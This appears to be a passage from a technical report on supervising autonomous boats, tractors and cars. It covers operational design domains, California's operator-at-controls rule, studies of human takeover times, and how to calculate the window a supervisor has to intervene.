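The degraded state requires a person to do extra work. Before noon the pilot could perhaps have looked away between alarms, but afterwards the pilot has to keep watch by eye in place of the radar. IMO tells owners to include degraded states when they work out how many people a vessel needs, because an owner who plans only for normal operation will be short of a pilot when the radar fails.

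If the owner had not provided for it, the same failure would have taken the boat out of its envelope at noon. Owners therefore have a reason to write generous envelopes, since permitting a degraded state avoids an interruption. The main checks on this are the risk assessment and the authority's approval.

One passage in the system design chapter of IMO's code uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at a reduced level of performance, although the code's own definitions would usually make that a degraded state. Designers are safer following the definitions, because a boat that is working less well has not necessarily reached a safer condition.

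### Limits a machine cannot sense

IMO says that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, and that people should receive an alert when a critical system has left its ODD or is about to. It leaves the method to the designer.

A boat can easily check some limits by comparing its position with the boundary, reading its battery level and timing the delay on its radio link. A motion sensor measures the waves around the boat, but the boat also needs a forecast to warn that they are about to exceed the limit.

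The cap on traffic is harder to apply because the boat can count only the ships it detects. Leisure craft often do not carry AIS, the radio system ships use to broadcast their identity and position, and they are difficult to detect by other means. A failing radar picks up fewer ships, so the sea appears emptier as the radar gets worse. Software can catch some failures by comparing sensors. If AIS shows a ship two miles away and the radar shows nothing there, one of them is probably wrong. This check does not work when no ships are nearby, because the sensors then have nothing to detect.

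The boat's sensors cannot check some other limits at all. A downward-looking sonar measures the depth under the hull but not the height of a rock 50 m ahead. Every sensor may miss an unmarked fishing net. Where the ODD relies on a person, the pilot's attention is also one of the conditions, and a click on a screen is weak evidence that the pilot has understood the scene.

A limit like this still belongs in the envelope, with a named person responsible for checking it. The owner can also replace it with a stricter limit that the boat can measure. For example, "no fishing nets" might become a ban on entering known fishing grounds during the months when fishing boats work there. This reduces the area the boat can survey, and it protects the boat only if local fishermen keep to their usual grounds.

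### Matching the watch to the water

A best-practice guide for hydrographic surveyors, written around 2020, gives a method for deciding how closely to watch a boat based on both its autonomy and the risk in its surroundings.

At Level 1, a person steers the boat by remote control. At Level 2, the boat follows a fixed list of waypoints. At Level 3, it can also avoid hazards known beforehand, such as charted shoals or a forbidden area, and at Level 4 it can also react to hazards it senses itself. At Level 5, it plans or substantially changes its own mission, taking into account its objectives, fuel, obstacles and the condition of its sensors.

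Surroundings are low-risk if other vessels, fishing gear and obstacles are unlikely and the weather is mild. They are medium-risk if the boat may meet ships and winds of up to 25 knots, but is not expected to meet leisure craft or fishing gear. High-risk water is likely to contain other vessels or fishing gear, and may have shoals that the survey cannot avoid. The scale excludes dangerous weather because the boat should stay in port.

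Supervision can take three forms. In attended operation, a person watches continuously and is ready to act. In monitored operation, the person does other work, checks at regular intervals and relies partly on alarms, but is near enough and has a good enough link to intervene. In independent operation, the person reviews progress occasionally and may be too far away to help quickly.

The guide's main rules follow from what the boat can do without help. A boat that cannot detect hazards needs a continuous watch wherever hazards are likely. One that cannot steer around them by itself should not operate independently there. Every boat should have a continuous watch close to shore. A boat whose control screen cannot sound an alarm should also have one, since a fault could otherwise go unnoticed.

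Applied to the example survey, the method gives different answers in two places. The table assumes a current of one knot towards the land.

| | Block 50 nautical miles offshore, 40 m deep | Same block moved to a harbour approach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely company | Occasional ships | Leisure craft, fishing gear, shoals |
| Risk of the surroundings | Medium | High |
| Drift to land if the engine stops | About 50 hours | About 10 minutes from rocks 300 m away |
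| Watch for a Level 2 boat | Attended, to be cautious | Attended, or no survey |
| Watch for a Level 4 boat | Monitored | Attended |

A pilot who checks the boat every 15 minutes could easily intervene in time offshore, but near the harbour the boat might hit the rocks before the next check.

The classification can also change during the job. On line 12, the example boat met an anchored fishing boat, a sign of fishing gear nearby. That part of the block is therefore high-risk, and the pilot should watch continuously until the example boat is clear of it. XOCEAN's pilots off Scilly kept a closer watch than this method would normally require for a Level 4 boat.

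A single level for the whole boat can mislead. A boat may be at Level 4 for avoiding ships because it uses laser ranging, but at Level 1 for grounding because it can't measure the depth under its keel. The supervisor has to set the watch to suit whichever likely hazard the boat handles worst. The guide also warns against trusting the total on a risk score sheet, since a good score for weather can offset a bad one for the radio link. Its categories come from experience at sea, not accident rates, so they are better for deciding what to discuss before launch than for calculating how safe the survey will be.

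No boat had reached Level 5 when the guide appeared, but boats now do parts of that work. The boats on Lake Superior planned their own lines, and those that Toyomoto and colleagues tested in 2025 changed their paths while under way. IMO went further in 2026 and wrote provisions for navigation systems that develop a whole voyage plan. Choosing a form of supervision is still necessary, because a boat that plans well can fail to detect a kayak.

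### California's operator at the controls

California's farm rule requires the same supervision almost everywhere. Section 3441(b) of the state's workplace safety code says somebody must be "stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever a self-propelled farm machine is moving under its own power (reproduced in Kernazitskas, 2022, *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*). That person may ride somewhere other than the driver's seat, but needs controls within reach. According to Agri-Pulse, a farming news service, the state wrote the rule in the 1970s to prevent rollovers and stop workers jumping off moving machines.

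Under the exception, an operator may walk beside a machine only if a furrow guides it. The operator must have a good view of the machine's path and of any employees nearby, stay within 10 feet of the controls, be able to reach them without climbing, and keep the speed to 2 mph or less. At 2 mph, a machine covers 10 feet in about three and a half seconds. The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news outlet, presents the 10-foot limit as applying to any operator away from the driver's seat, but the rule applies it only to furrow-guided machines.

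Manufacturers have twice asked for a wider exception. In the first petition, their trade association proposed letting operators work from off the machine if they followed the manufacturer's instructions. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board (2019), which sets the state's workplace safety rules, refused. Cal/OSHA, the agency that enforces those rules, had found very little data for judging the machines' safety.

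The second petition, from Monarch Tractor in December 2021, was more detailed. A new tractor would first work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator on board. It would then work another 500 hours, spread over all four seasons, with nobody on board. During this stage, a remote operator on site would receive an alert whenever the tractor detected an obstacle. Any accident or close call would keep the tractor from moving to the next stage. The tractor would also have to stop before anyone came within seven feet.

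Kernazitskas, a safety engineer on the staff of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, thought the old wording didn't make clear whether somebody supervising from a laptop was "at the vehicular controls", and recommended an advisory committee. Cal/OSHA considered the wording clear and the evidence insufficient. In 2022 the board agreed with Cal/OSHA, called new rules "premature" and told its staff to follow a trial that Monarch was already running.

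Cal/OSHA had approved that trial in August 2021 for two employers and up to five years. According to Kernazitskas, the tractor gave a warning when someone was 16 to 33 feet away, slowed down at 7 to 16 feet, and stopped if anyone came within 7 feet. Monarch's data showed that its tractors detected workers thousands of times a month, but that count does not measure how many people they missed.

### The empty field

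Driverless machines do work in California, because Cal/OSHA's authority covers only places of employment. The trade magazine Rice Farming reports that, under a Cal/OSHA memorandum, a field without workers does not count as a worksite, so the rule does not apply there. The magazine gives the example of orchard sprayers made by the Californian company GUSS. One person in a pickup at the edge of the field watches up to eight of them on a laptop.

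It is less clear how empty the field must be, since the person in the pickup is presumably at work too. Agri-Pulse describes the test as whether any workers are in the "zone of danger", which could be much smaller than a field. Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, told The Mendocino Voice that she understood the rule to bar driverless operation when employees are in the work area. She said that night work by six 900-pound vineyard robots near Hopland fitted the empty-field case. By the end of August 2026, Cal/OSHA had not confirmed her reading.

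"No workers present" is another limit that is hard for the machine to sense. A camera can detect a person in the next row more easily than it can establish that nobody is crouching behind the vines. A grower who relies on the field being empty therefore needs something besides the machine's own sensors, such as a locked gate or a head count at the end of the shift.

### How to get the safety data

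In November 2024 the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board told its staff to convene an advisory committee. The board's *Virtual Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) lists planning data collection among the committee's tasks. The committee met three times in 2025 and reached an impasse over data. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice that the unions wanted data from Californian farms and that "data cannot be collected under existing law". Two farm-worker organisations on the committee, the UFW Foundation and the CRLA Foundation, did not answer the outlet's questions about this, so the account of the impasse comes from the growers' side.

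Miiller is largely right about unsupervised work around people, but he overstates his point. Companies can apply, as Monarch did, for an experimental variance, which permits testing outside the rule. The process is slow, and Agri-Pulse reported that only Monarch had completed it, although another company, Agtonomy, had applied. Monarch then laid off 97 workers in November 2025. The existing rule also seems to allow tests with an operator at the controls, who could record every time the machine missed a person or needed help. These tests would measure the detection failures that matter most, though they would not show how field workers behave around a tractor with an empty seat.

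Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture* reports that the committee also discussed substitutes, including trials from other states, John Deere's simulations, and ISO 18497, an international design standard for automated farm machines. John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin, said the difficulty with out-of-state data was whether people would trust it. He also wanted records of what a machine detected and how it avoided an accident, not just a total of accident-free hours. A state pesticide scientist doubted that agencies could process so much data before the technology changed.

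Shutske's objection to counting hours is strong. If accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, 500 hours without one rules out only rates higher than about one in 167 hours (500 divided by 3), with 95 per cent confidence. A tractor that injured somebody every 300 hours on average would have nearly a one-in-five chance of completing the 500 hours without an injury. Monarch's proposal was stricter because it also counted close calls, which are more common, but counting them helps only if somebody records them honestly.

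### Whose safety the rule protects

Growers argue that the surest way to protect tractor drivers is to remove them from the tractor. Monarch's petition attributed about a third of farm deaths to tractor accidents, and a driverless sprayer also keeps people away from pesticides. Larry Jacobs, an organic vegetable grower, told the board that his staff loved the equipment because it made their jobs easier. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau called the ban "absurd", since similar machines already work without a rider in parks and along roadsides. Agri-Pulse reports both men's comments and investors' fear that young companies would run out of money while waiting for permits.

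Workers' representatives want evidence and a say in how companies gather it. In 2022, union-affiliated board members criticised Monarch for leaving unions out of its trial (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). David Thomas, the board's chair at the time, said in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* that representative workers had to be involved "at some point". Labour advocates later asked for a slow and limited start. Rob Carrion, a committee member from the Operating Engineers union, wanted more information on accidents and near misses. The committee found almost no injury data from California or abroad, partly because accident reports do not separate autonomous tractors from ordinary ones.

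Much of this disagreement is about whose safety is at stake. Removing the driver protects the driver, and in an otherwise empty field that has little downside. Near a picking crew, it also removes someone who might have seen a worker bend down in front of the wheels. If the level of supervision depended on who was nearby, as it does when hydrographic surveyors work near other vessels, regulators could accept the growers' argument for spraying an empty orchard without accepting it for harvest work.

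The board's staff have suggested steps in that direction. Agri-Pulse lists four options: allow only light, slow machines around people; require a safety driver or a nearby observer during tests; have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale and receive reports of near misses; or keep the present rule and its variances. The first option would suit the vineyard robots but not a full-size tractor. The third would produce the data the unions want, but growers doubt Cal/OSHA has enough staff to run it. On 31 August 2026, The Mendocino Voice reported that the board had given no formal notice of a new rule. Its next meeting was due on 17 September.

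## Measuring how long people need to take over

Rødseth and colleagues offered only rough estimates of T_MR, the longest time a supervisor may need to respond. Experiments have produced better figures for cars, and a survey some for ships. These figures range from under a second to half an hour, partly because people and situations differ and partly because researchers stop timing at different points.

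### The stages of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading a magazine while the car drives itself along a motorway, and a chime sounds. The driver has to notice the chime, put the magazine down, look at the road, understand what is happening, decide what to do and do it. The driver then has to settle the car in its lane at a suitable speed. These stages overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still looking for the reason for the chime.

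Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, timed several of these stages in a driving simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. The simulated car drove at 120 km/h on a German motorway and prompted the driver to take over in five situations. Some participants read articles on a tablet, and others played Tetris, which the researchers chose because it is hard to stop playing. The table shows when 90 per cent of the highly distracted drivers had reached each stage.

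| Stage | What the researchers recorded | Time after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | First glance at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Getting ready | Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Acting | Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| Checking the surroundings | First glances at the mirror and speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Drivers had their hands and feet in place in about half the time they took to check the mirror and speedometer. At 120 km/h, the car travels another 200 to 270 m between those two points. A driver can brake for a queue ahead without checking the mirror, but cannot know whether the next lane is free. Even a glance in the mirror does not prove that the driver understands the traffic. Automation accounted for only part of the delay. The distracted drivers were up to five seconds slower than a comparison group who were already driving by hand when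 they received a warning at the same moment.

Most studies report a single "takeover time", but they define it differently. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes two conventions. Some researchers measure until the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the second, because the time people take to get their hands in place varies little between situations and may be mostly reflex.

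Neither convention measures how long the driver takes to understand the scene. The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment by Lu and colleagues that tried to time this stage separately. They showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the positions of the cars. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this well, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. A driver rarely needs a complete map of the traffic to act safely, so these times are probably longer than most takeovers require. They do show that judging speeds takes longer than locating cars, and a driver changing lanes needs to do both.

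### After the driver has taken over

*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) treats stabilisation as a separate stage, because a driver who has grabbed the wheel or braked still has to resolve the situation and carry on driving. It cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing more to avoid a collision. If timing ended when the driver braked, these cases would be recorded as takeovers.

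Different factors also affect the two parts of a takeover. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator experiment with 30 drivers, the first reaction came after 3.12 seconds on average. Visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration did not significantly affect this time. But the gap and the acceleration did affect how long drivers then took to bring their own car under control, so timing only the first reaction would have missed the effect of traffic.

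*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers recorded on real roads by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars, who may take over whenever they choose. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights, which left 6,206 takeovers. In 2,031 of these, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off.

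Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of the 2,031 cases, the lowest value in the five seconds after the switch was lower than in the five seconds before it. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch. People tend to take over when a gap is closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes take effect, so the drop doesn't mean that the drivers made matters worse. But the most dangerous moment often comes when a person is already in control, after many studies would have stopped timing.

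These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, which gave them an advantage. Many also belonged to a community that shares recordings from openpilot, an add-on driving system, so they may know their cars better than most people. A driver who has been reading probably needs longer to recover. In earlier road tests that Bazilinskyy and colleagues summarise, drivers took at least 15 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as they do in normal driving again.

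### Where the 26-second figure comes from

The often-cited range of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers to resume control of an automated car comes from Eriksson and Stanton's *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), a simulator study of 26 drivers. Earlier research had concentrated on emergencies, so Eriksson and Stanton studied routine cases, such as leaving a motorway at a planned exit. The participants were aged 20 to 52 and drove at 70 mph, according to *Over to You, Automation* (2017), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which published the study. They either monitored the car or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take over. Those reading were slower, and their times varied more.

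Nothing on the simulated road required the participants to hurry, so the slowest time could be much longer than the same person would need in an emergency. Designers still have to account for it, because a driver who could respond in five seconds may take 25 if the request does not convey urgency. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers wanted designers to consider the range of times as well as the average.

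*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of results, with 520 from 129 studies, almost all of them done in simulators. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds. At the slow end, one group averaged 19.8 seconds after a request that came with a 60-second countdown. At the fast end, people told to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign needed 0.87 seconds. These two groups had different tasks, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do it quickly.

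Liang and colleagues refer to these results as 520 takeover cases, but each is the mean or median for a group of people in one experimental condition, so the results would not show that one person took 20 seconds in a group that averaged three. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, point out that individual drivers may have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The figure of 2.72 seconds is compatible with Eriksson and Stanton's 25.7 because it is an average of averages, mostly from more urgent situations, while theirs is the slowest single response in a relaxed one.

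### Films, puzzles and cotton-wool popcorn

The Department for Transport's study tested members of the public while they did things people might do in a self-driving car. Lacuna, a research agency, ran it with University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, using a driving simulator at each site. The 97 participants each made eight short journeys. The car drove itself for two to four minutes and then issued a takeover request, either because it was approaching roadworks at 68 mph or because a traffic jam moving at 37 mph had cleared.

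While the car drove, the participants watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn, using cotton balls. On some journeys they had no other task. The researchers told them to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and allowed them 30 seconds.

Average takeover times ranged from about 3.1 seconds for people with no other task to about 5.3 seconds for people who had been playing Tetris. Individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds, and the slowest person had been reading a magazine. Some participants took longer than 10 seconds, the minimum that United Nations rules give the driver of a car with an automated lane-keeping system. A few took as long as 15 seconds even though they weren't holding anything. The researchers suggest that they may have been studying the road before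 taking control.

A quick takeover was not necessarily a good one. At both sites, more than 90 per cent of magazine readers put the magazine away before driving, but at UCL only 12 per cent of those holding a phone put it away first. Some drove off with the game still playing music on the passenger seat and kept glancing at it or trying to turn it off. They took over faster than the people at UCL who took the time to put the lid back on their pen after doing a puzzle.

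The study also looked for signs that drivers understood why they had been asked to take over. They rarely checked their mirrors. About one in six at UCL and one in ten at Loughborough never reached the appropriate speed, which meant slowing for the roadworks or speeding up with the traffic. Drivers with no other task took an average of 18.9 seconds to slow down at UCL and 2.6 seconds at Loughborough, a difference so large that the slowing times are hard to use. Both groups were ordinary drivers, so the difference more likely comes from the simulators or the procedure than from the people. The sites also measured takeover time differently. UCL stopped the clock when the driver first touched the wheel or pedals, and Loughborough stopped it when the participant said "Ready to drive".

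### What makes people faster or slower

Takeover time seems to depend more on what the driver's hands and eyes are doing than on whether the driver is busy. Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when they were not holding a device and had no visual task. In the British study, drinking water slowed people least, probably because they looked around between sips and were seldom holding the cup when the request came. A phone conversation, which leaves the eyes free, made little difference in a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues that Liang and colleagues tabulate. It added 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to younger drivers' average times.

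Traffic had a larger effect in the same experiment. Younger drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. The older group was no slower. Another study in the same table found that older drivers took about 0.7 seconds longer than younger ones after reading, but Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age across all their studies. In the British study, people took less than half a second longer at roadworks than when a jam cleared, though a car at motorway speed still travels about 15 m in that time.

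People respond faster when they have less time, which complicates measuring how long they need. One experiment in Liang and colleagues' review gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds before the car reached its limit. They took 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds respectively. People use some of the extra time they are given, at least up to a point, so a time measured under one deadline may not hold under another. In these experiments the time needed depends partly on the time available, although Rødseth and colleagues treat the two as separate quantities. People who rush to meet a short deadline also tend to take over less well.

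How quickly and safely people take over also depends on the control they use. Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*, had 30 Norwegian drivers aged 23 to 38 switch off the automation with the pedals, a dedicated button or the steering wheel. On their last run, the drivers came round a bend at 110 km/h to find two crashed cars in their lane, five seconds away. The pedals generally gave the fastest and safest takeovers. The button was the slowest and left the smallest margin before a collision, probably because pressing it doesn't slow the car, so the driver has to make a second movement.

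People take over faster with practice. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers who had already been through one takeover in an experiment responded sooner to later ones. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite two road studies in which response times also fell over several rides. This is encouraging for training, but designers may learn little from an experiment with many requests about a driver who gets one every few months.

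Researchers have not agreed on a safe takeover time for all drivers because so many factors affect it. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025), in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems*, conclude that 10 seconds is often enough after an undemanding task, but that drivers may need longer when they face a sudden obstacle, are in city traffic or have been deeply absorbed in a task. However, a sudden obstacle may leave them less than 10 seconds to respond.

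### When the master is called to the bridge

Merchant ships already have an arrangement that resembles conditional autonomy. A junior officer runs the bridge and calls the master when something goes beyond the officer's experience or authority. Until then, the ship runs without the master's involvement. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used this similarity to estimate how long a takeover at sea might take. They surveyed 47 master mariners online, all men, 38 of whom had been called to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each over their careers.

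The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge in an emergency and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. The longest estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call. Nine of the 47 masters estimated five minutes for an emergency, and eight of those nine had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in five minutes and 3 nautical miles in ten minutes. Experience made practically no difference to the estimates.

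Wróbel and colleagues also asked the masters about particular events. In their most recent emergency, the masters remembered needing 3.2 minutes and having 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful one they could recall, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. The masters seem to hurry to the bridge at about the same pace whatever the problem, and to learn how urgent it is when they arrive.

On average, then, the masters had a margin of at least five minutes, but we can't tell from the averages whether every master had one. For example, a master could have needed 10 minutes when only eight were available, and so arrived too late.

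The data also come from memory. People are poor at recalling how many minutes they took to do something under stress, and a master may not want to report a slow response. Only 37 of the 47 respondents answered every question. The researchers sent the invitation through shipping companies and seafarers' associations and asked people to pass it on, so nobody knows how many declined. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative and that the answers are self-reported rather than measured.

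Even with perfect records, the comparison with an autonomous ship would be rough. While the master is on the way, the officer is still on the bridge and can slow down or turn. The officer can also explain the problem in person, which the masters found more helpful than the bridge alarms. Software that has reached its limits may be unable to do either. Compared with the masters' answers, Rødseth and colleagues' estimate of one minute for crew who are awake but busy looks optimistic for anyone who is not already near the bridge. The survey is less useful for checking their 20-minute estimate for crew who are asleep, because the published averages combine masters who were in bed with those who were up.

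Wróbel and colleagues expect operators in a remote operations centre to sit close to their consoles, which should save the time a master spends getting to the bridge. But the masters gave a single figure for getting to the bridge and understanding the situation, so the two times can't be separated. A master on the bridge can also look out of the window, feel the ship's motion and question the officer, while a remote operator has to rely on cameras, charts and sensor readings, and may first have to work out which of several boats needs help. Neither the masters' recollections nor the driving experiments measure how long a remote operator needs to understand the situation.

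### Why the slowest people matter most

Suppose nine drivers take over in 3 seconds and a tenth takes 20. A car that allows 10 seconds gives one driver in ten too little time, even though it allows more than twice the average of 4.7 seconds. In real takeovers, too, most people take a similar time and a few take much longer, because response times can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12 per cent higher than the median, the time that half the participants beat, because a few very slow responses raise the mean.

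The average takeover time is still useful. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had more variation. A task that slows the typical driver is therefore a sign that some drivers will be much slower still, though designers cannot work out from the average how slow those drivers will be.

Experiments are also too small to reliably capture the slowest takeovers. The British study planned eight journeys for each of 97 people, or 776 takeovers. If one takeover in 1,000 were dangerously slow, there would be a 46 per cent chance that none would occur in the study. Yet at the same rate, 100,000 cars that each issued one takeover request a day would produce about 100 dangerously slow takeovers daily.

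Even that calculation is optimistic, because it treats the 776 takeovers as independent. The researchers noticed that the long delays after phone tasks tended to come from participants who were also slow after other tasks. If one person in 100 is consistently slow, a sample of 97 has a 38 per cent chance of including nobody like that. Such a person would be at risk with every takeover request, and a car that suits the average driver would not protect them. Calculating the time limit therefore includes deciding what share of the slowest people a machine must allow for.

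### When people know the request is coming

Participants in takeover experiments know that a takeover is coming. In the British study, all eight journeys ended in a takeover request within four minutes. Eriksson and Stanton asked participants to hand over control or take it back whenever the car prompted them, so they also knew to expect requests. Karimi and colleagues let people practise before each run. Kuehn and colleagues told participants that the car would detect every situation it could not handle and warn them in good time, which it did. None of these studies tested people who had commuted for three months with a system that had never required them to take over.

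Participants' readiness probably makes the measured times too short, particularly for the first stages. Someone half listening for a chime will notice it sooner and already know what it means, whereas a driver in everyday use may have to remember what the sound is. Long uneventful periods also reduce attention, an effect that a four-minute journey cannot reproduce.

Other features of a simulator lengthen response times. A crash there hurts nobody, so participants can safely finish a paragraph or put the lid on a pen before taking over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that response times have been shorter on real roads than in simulators. Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded while testing automated cars. The manufacturers' average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. But test drivers are likely to be watching the road for trouble, so their times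 better represent drivers who are still paying attention than drivers who have been told they don't need to.

It isn't clear which of these effects is larger, and the answer may differ between the typical driver and the slowest. Real danger should speed up drivers who have noticed the request, but it doesn't help those who haven't noticed it or can't think what to do. To find out, researchers would have to record ordinary owners over months, with rare, unannounced requests. Wang and Zhou's recordings show that data collection on this scale is possible, but their drivers had Level 2 cars and always had to watch the road.

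## Calculating the intervention window

Designers need to know both how long supervisors take to get ready and how long the machine can keep things safe in the meantime. Experiments with drivers cannot provide the second figure, because it depends on what is approaching, how fast it is moving and how early the sensors detect it. Designers have to calculate it, and the boat or car has to keep recalculating it as it goes.

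### Two times and two scales

Rødseth and colleagues require the time available, T_DL, to exceed the time needed, T_MR. They also use both times to grade a ship on two scales, one for its automation and one for the people who look after it.

| Degree | Automation | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low: the machine needs a person at once (T_DL = 0) | None: nobody will respond (T_MR is infinite) |
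| 1 | Partial: the machine can manage for a while, but cannot calculate how long (T_DL > 0) | Available: a person needs about 20 minutes or more |
| 2 | Constrained: the machine can calculate that it will stay safe for at least a set time, t (T_DL > t) | Discontinuous: a person needs about a minute or more |
| 3 | Full: the machine never needs a person (T_DL is infinite) | Continuous: a person is at the controls (T_MR is about 0) |

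A ship has one degree from each column, and the two need not come from the same row. On a fine night at sea, a ship with constrained automation might have an empty bridge while the crew sleep. Entering port, the same ship might have low automation and somebody at the controls throughout. Some combinations are unsafe. For example, the crew of a ship with partial automation cannot all sleep, because the ship may need their help at any moment.

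Functions other than navigation may also need a person, and each function has its own deadline. Rødseth and colleagues use the shortest deadline for the whole ship. If the example survey boat has enough charge for three hours, will have to turn away from traffic in six minutes, and will reach shallow water in 90 seconds, its T_DL is 90 seconds. This rule does not account for two problems arriving together, when a supervisor busy with the first will be slower to deal with the second.

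Response times have no upper limit, so no finite T_DL can exceed all of them. A designer has to choose a time that, say, 99 out of 100 supervisors would meet, and rely on the fallback state for the other one. Rødseth and Wennersberg call the condition necessary, but it is not sufficient, because a supervisor who is ready in time may still make the wrong decision.

### Why the machine must calculate its own deadline

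Suppose an autopilot would keep a boat clear of danger for the next 40 minutes, but cannot calculate that time. A supervisor who needs one minute to respond could safely leave the desk, but cannot know this, because the screen would look the same if the time were ten seconds. Rødseth and Wennersberg therefore require continuous attention whenever the machine cannot calculate its T_DL, however long it turns out to be.

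Rødseth and Wennersberg describe T_DL as the shortest time for which a machine with constrained automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. At the edge of its ODD, the machine needs help immediately, so to give enough warning it has to stay within a smaller set of conditions, which they call the "constrained autonomy domain".

The size of the intervention window depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. Take a boat whose ODD ends at waves of 2.5 m, in an area where waves can build by 0.3 m an hour. If the supervisor needs 20 minutes to take over, the boat has to issue its takeover request when the waves reach 2.4 m. If the supervisor is at a desk and needs one minute, the boat can wait until the waves are almost 2.5 m.

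The prediction covers only hazards the machine can detect. If no sensor can detect an unmarked fishing net, T_DL for that net is zero, even while the screen shows six minutes until the next ship.

Braga and Fjørtoft (2025), in *MASS operations in port calls*, measure T_DL from the moment the automation detects a possible problem to the moment it must start its fallback. This refinement is useful because stopping or turning away also takes time. They propose monitoring T_DL and T_MR alongside the weather. In their example, a ship is in its normal state if the wind is below 10 knots, visibility is above 3 nautical miles, T_MR is below 20 seconds and T_DL is below 30 seconds. The limit on T_DL should be a minimum, because a ship with one second left would satisfy the maximum they give.

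### The formula and its uncertainties

For a hazard that gets steadily closer, the calculation is:

time available = (distance at detection − distance at the last safe point) ÷ closing speed − detection delay − link delay − manoeuvre time

Closing speed is how fast the gap between the two vessels is shrinking, counting the movement of both. Detection delay is the time the software takes to confirm that an object is real and work out where it is going. Link delay, which doesn't apply to a driver in the car, is the time the request and the pictures take to reach the supervisor plus the time the supervisor's command takes to get back.

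The last safe point can mean either the point by which the boat must have finished turning away or the point by which it must begin to turn. In the first case, the designer has to subtract the time the turn takes. In the second, the distance already allows for the turn, so subtracting the time would count it twice. In both cases, the point has to leave room for the machine's own fallback in case nobody responds.

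Every term in the formula is uncertain, and a cautious designer uses the unfavourable end of each range.

| Term | What can make it worse | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | Rain, high waves, a dirty or ageing sensor | The shortest distance at which detection is reliable |
| Last safe point | Wind or current that widens the turn | The farthest from the hazard |
| Closing speed | The other vessel speeds up or turns towards the boat | The highest plausible speed |
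| Detection delay | The software loses the object and has to find it again | The longest delay seen in tests |
| Link delay | A slow or interrupted satellite connection | The longest delay before the boat treats the link as lost |
| Manoeuvre time | A slow rudder or engine response | The slowest turn seen in tests |

Errors in distance and speed matter at any range, while a fixed delay matters most when time is short. A two-second link delay hardly affects a six-minute window, but it uses up a tenth of a 20-second one.

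Using the worst value of every term may give such a short window that the machine has to issue requests constantly. Designers could instead simulate many combinations of values and choose a window that nearly all of them allow. The simulations would have to let related problems occur together, since heavy rain can both shorten the radar's range and disrupt the satellite link.

### A ship three miles away

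The example survey boat is moving along its line at 4 knots when its radar picks up a ship 3 nautical miles ahead, coming straight towards it at 15 knots. The closing speed is 19 knots. If avoidance must begin by the time they are 1 mile apart, the calculation is:

(3 − 1) ÷ 19 = 0.105 hours, or about 6.3 minutes

If the software takes 30 seconds to confirm the ship's course and the link takes four seconds in all, just under 5.8 minutes remain.

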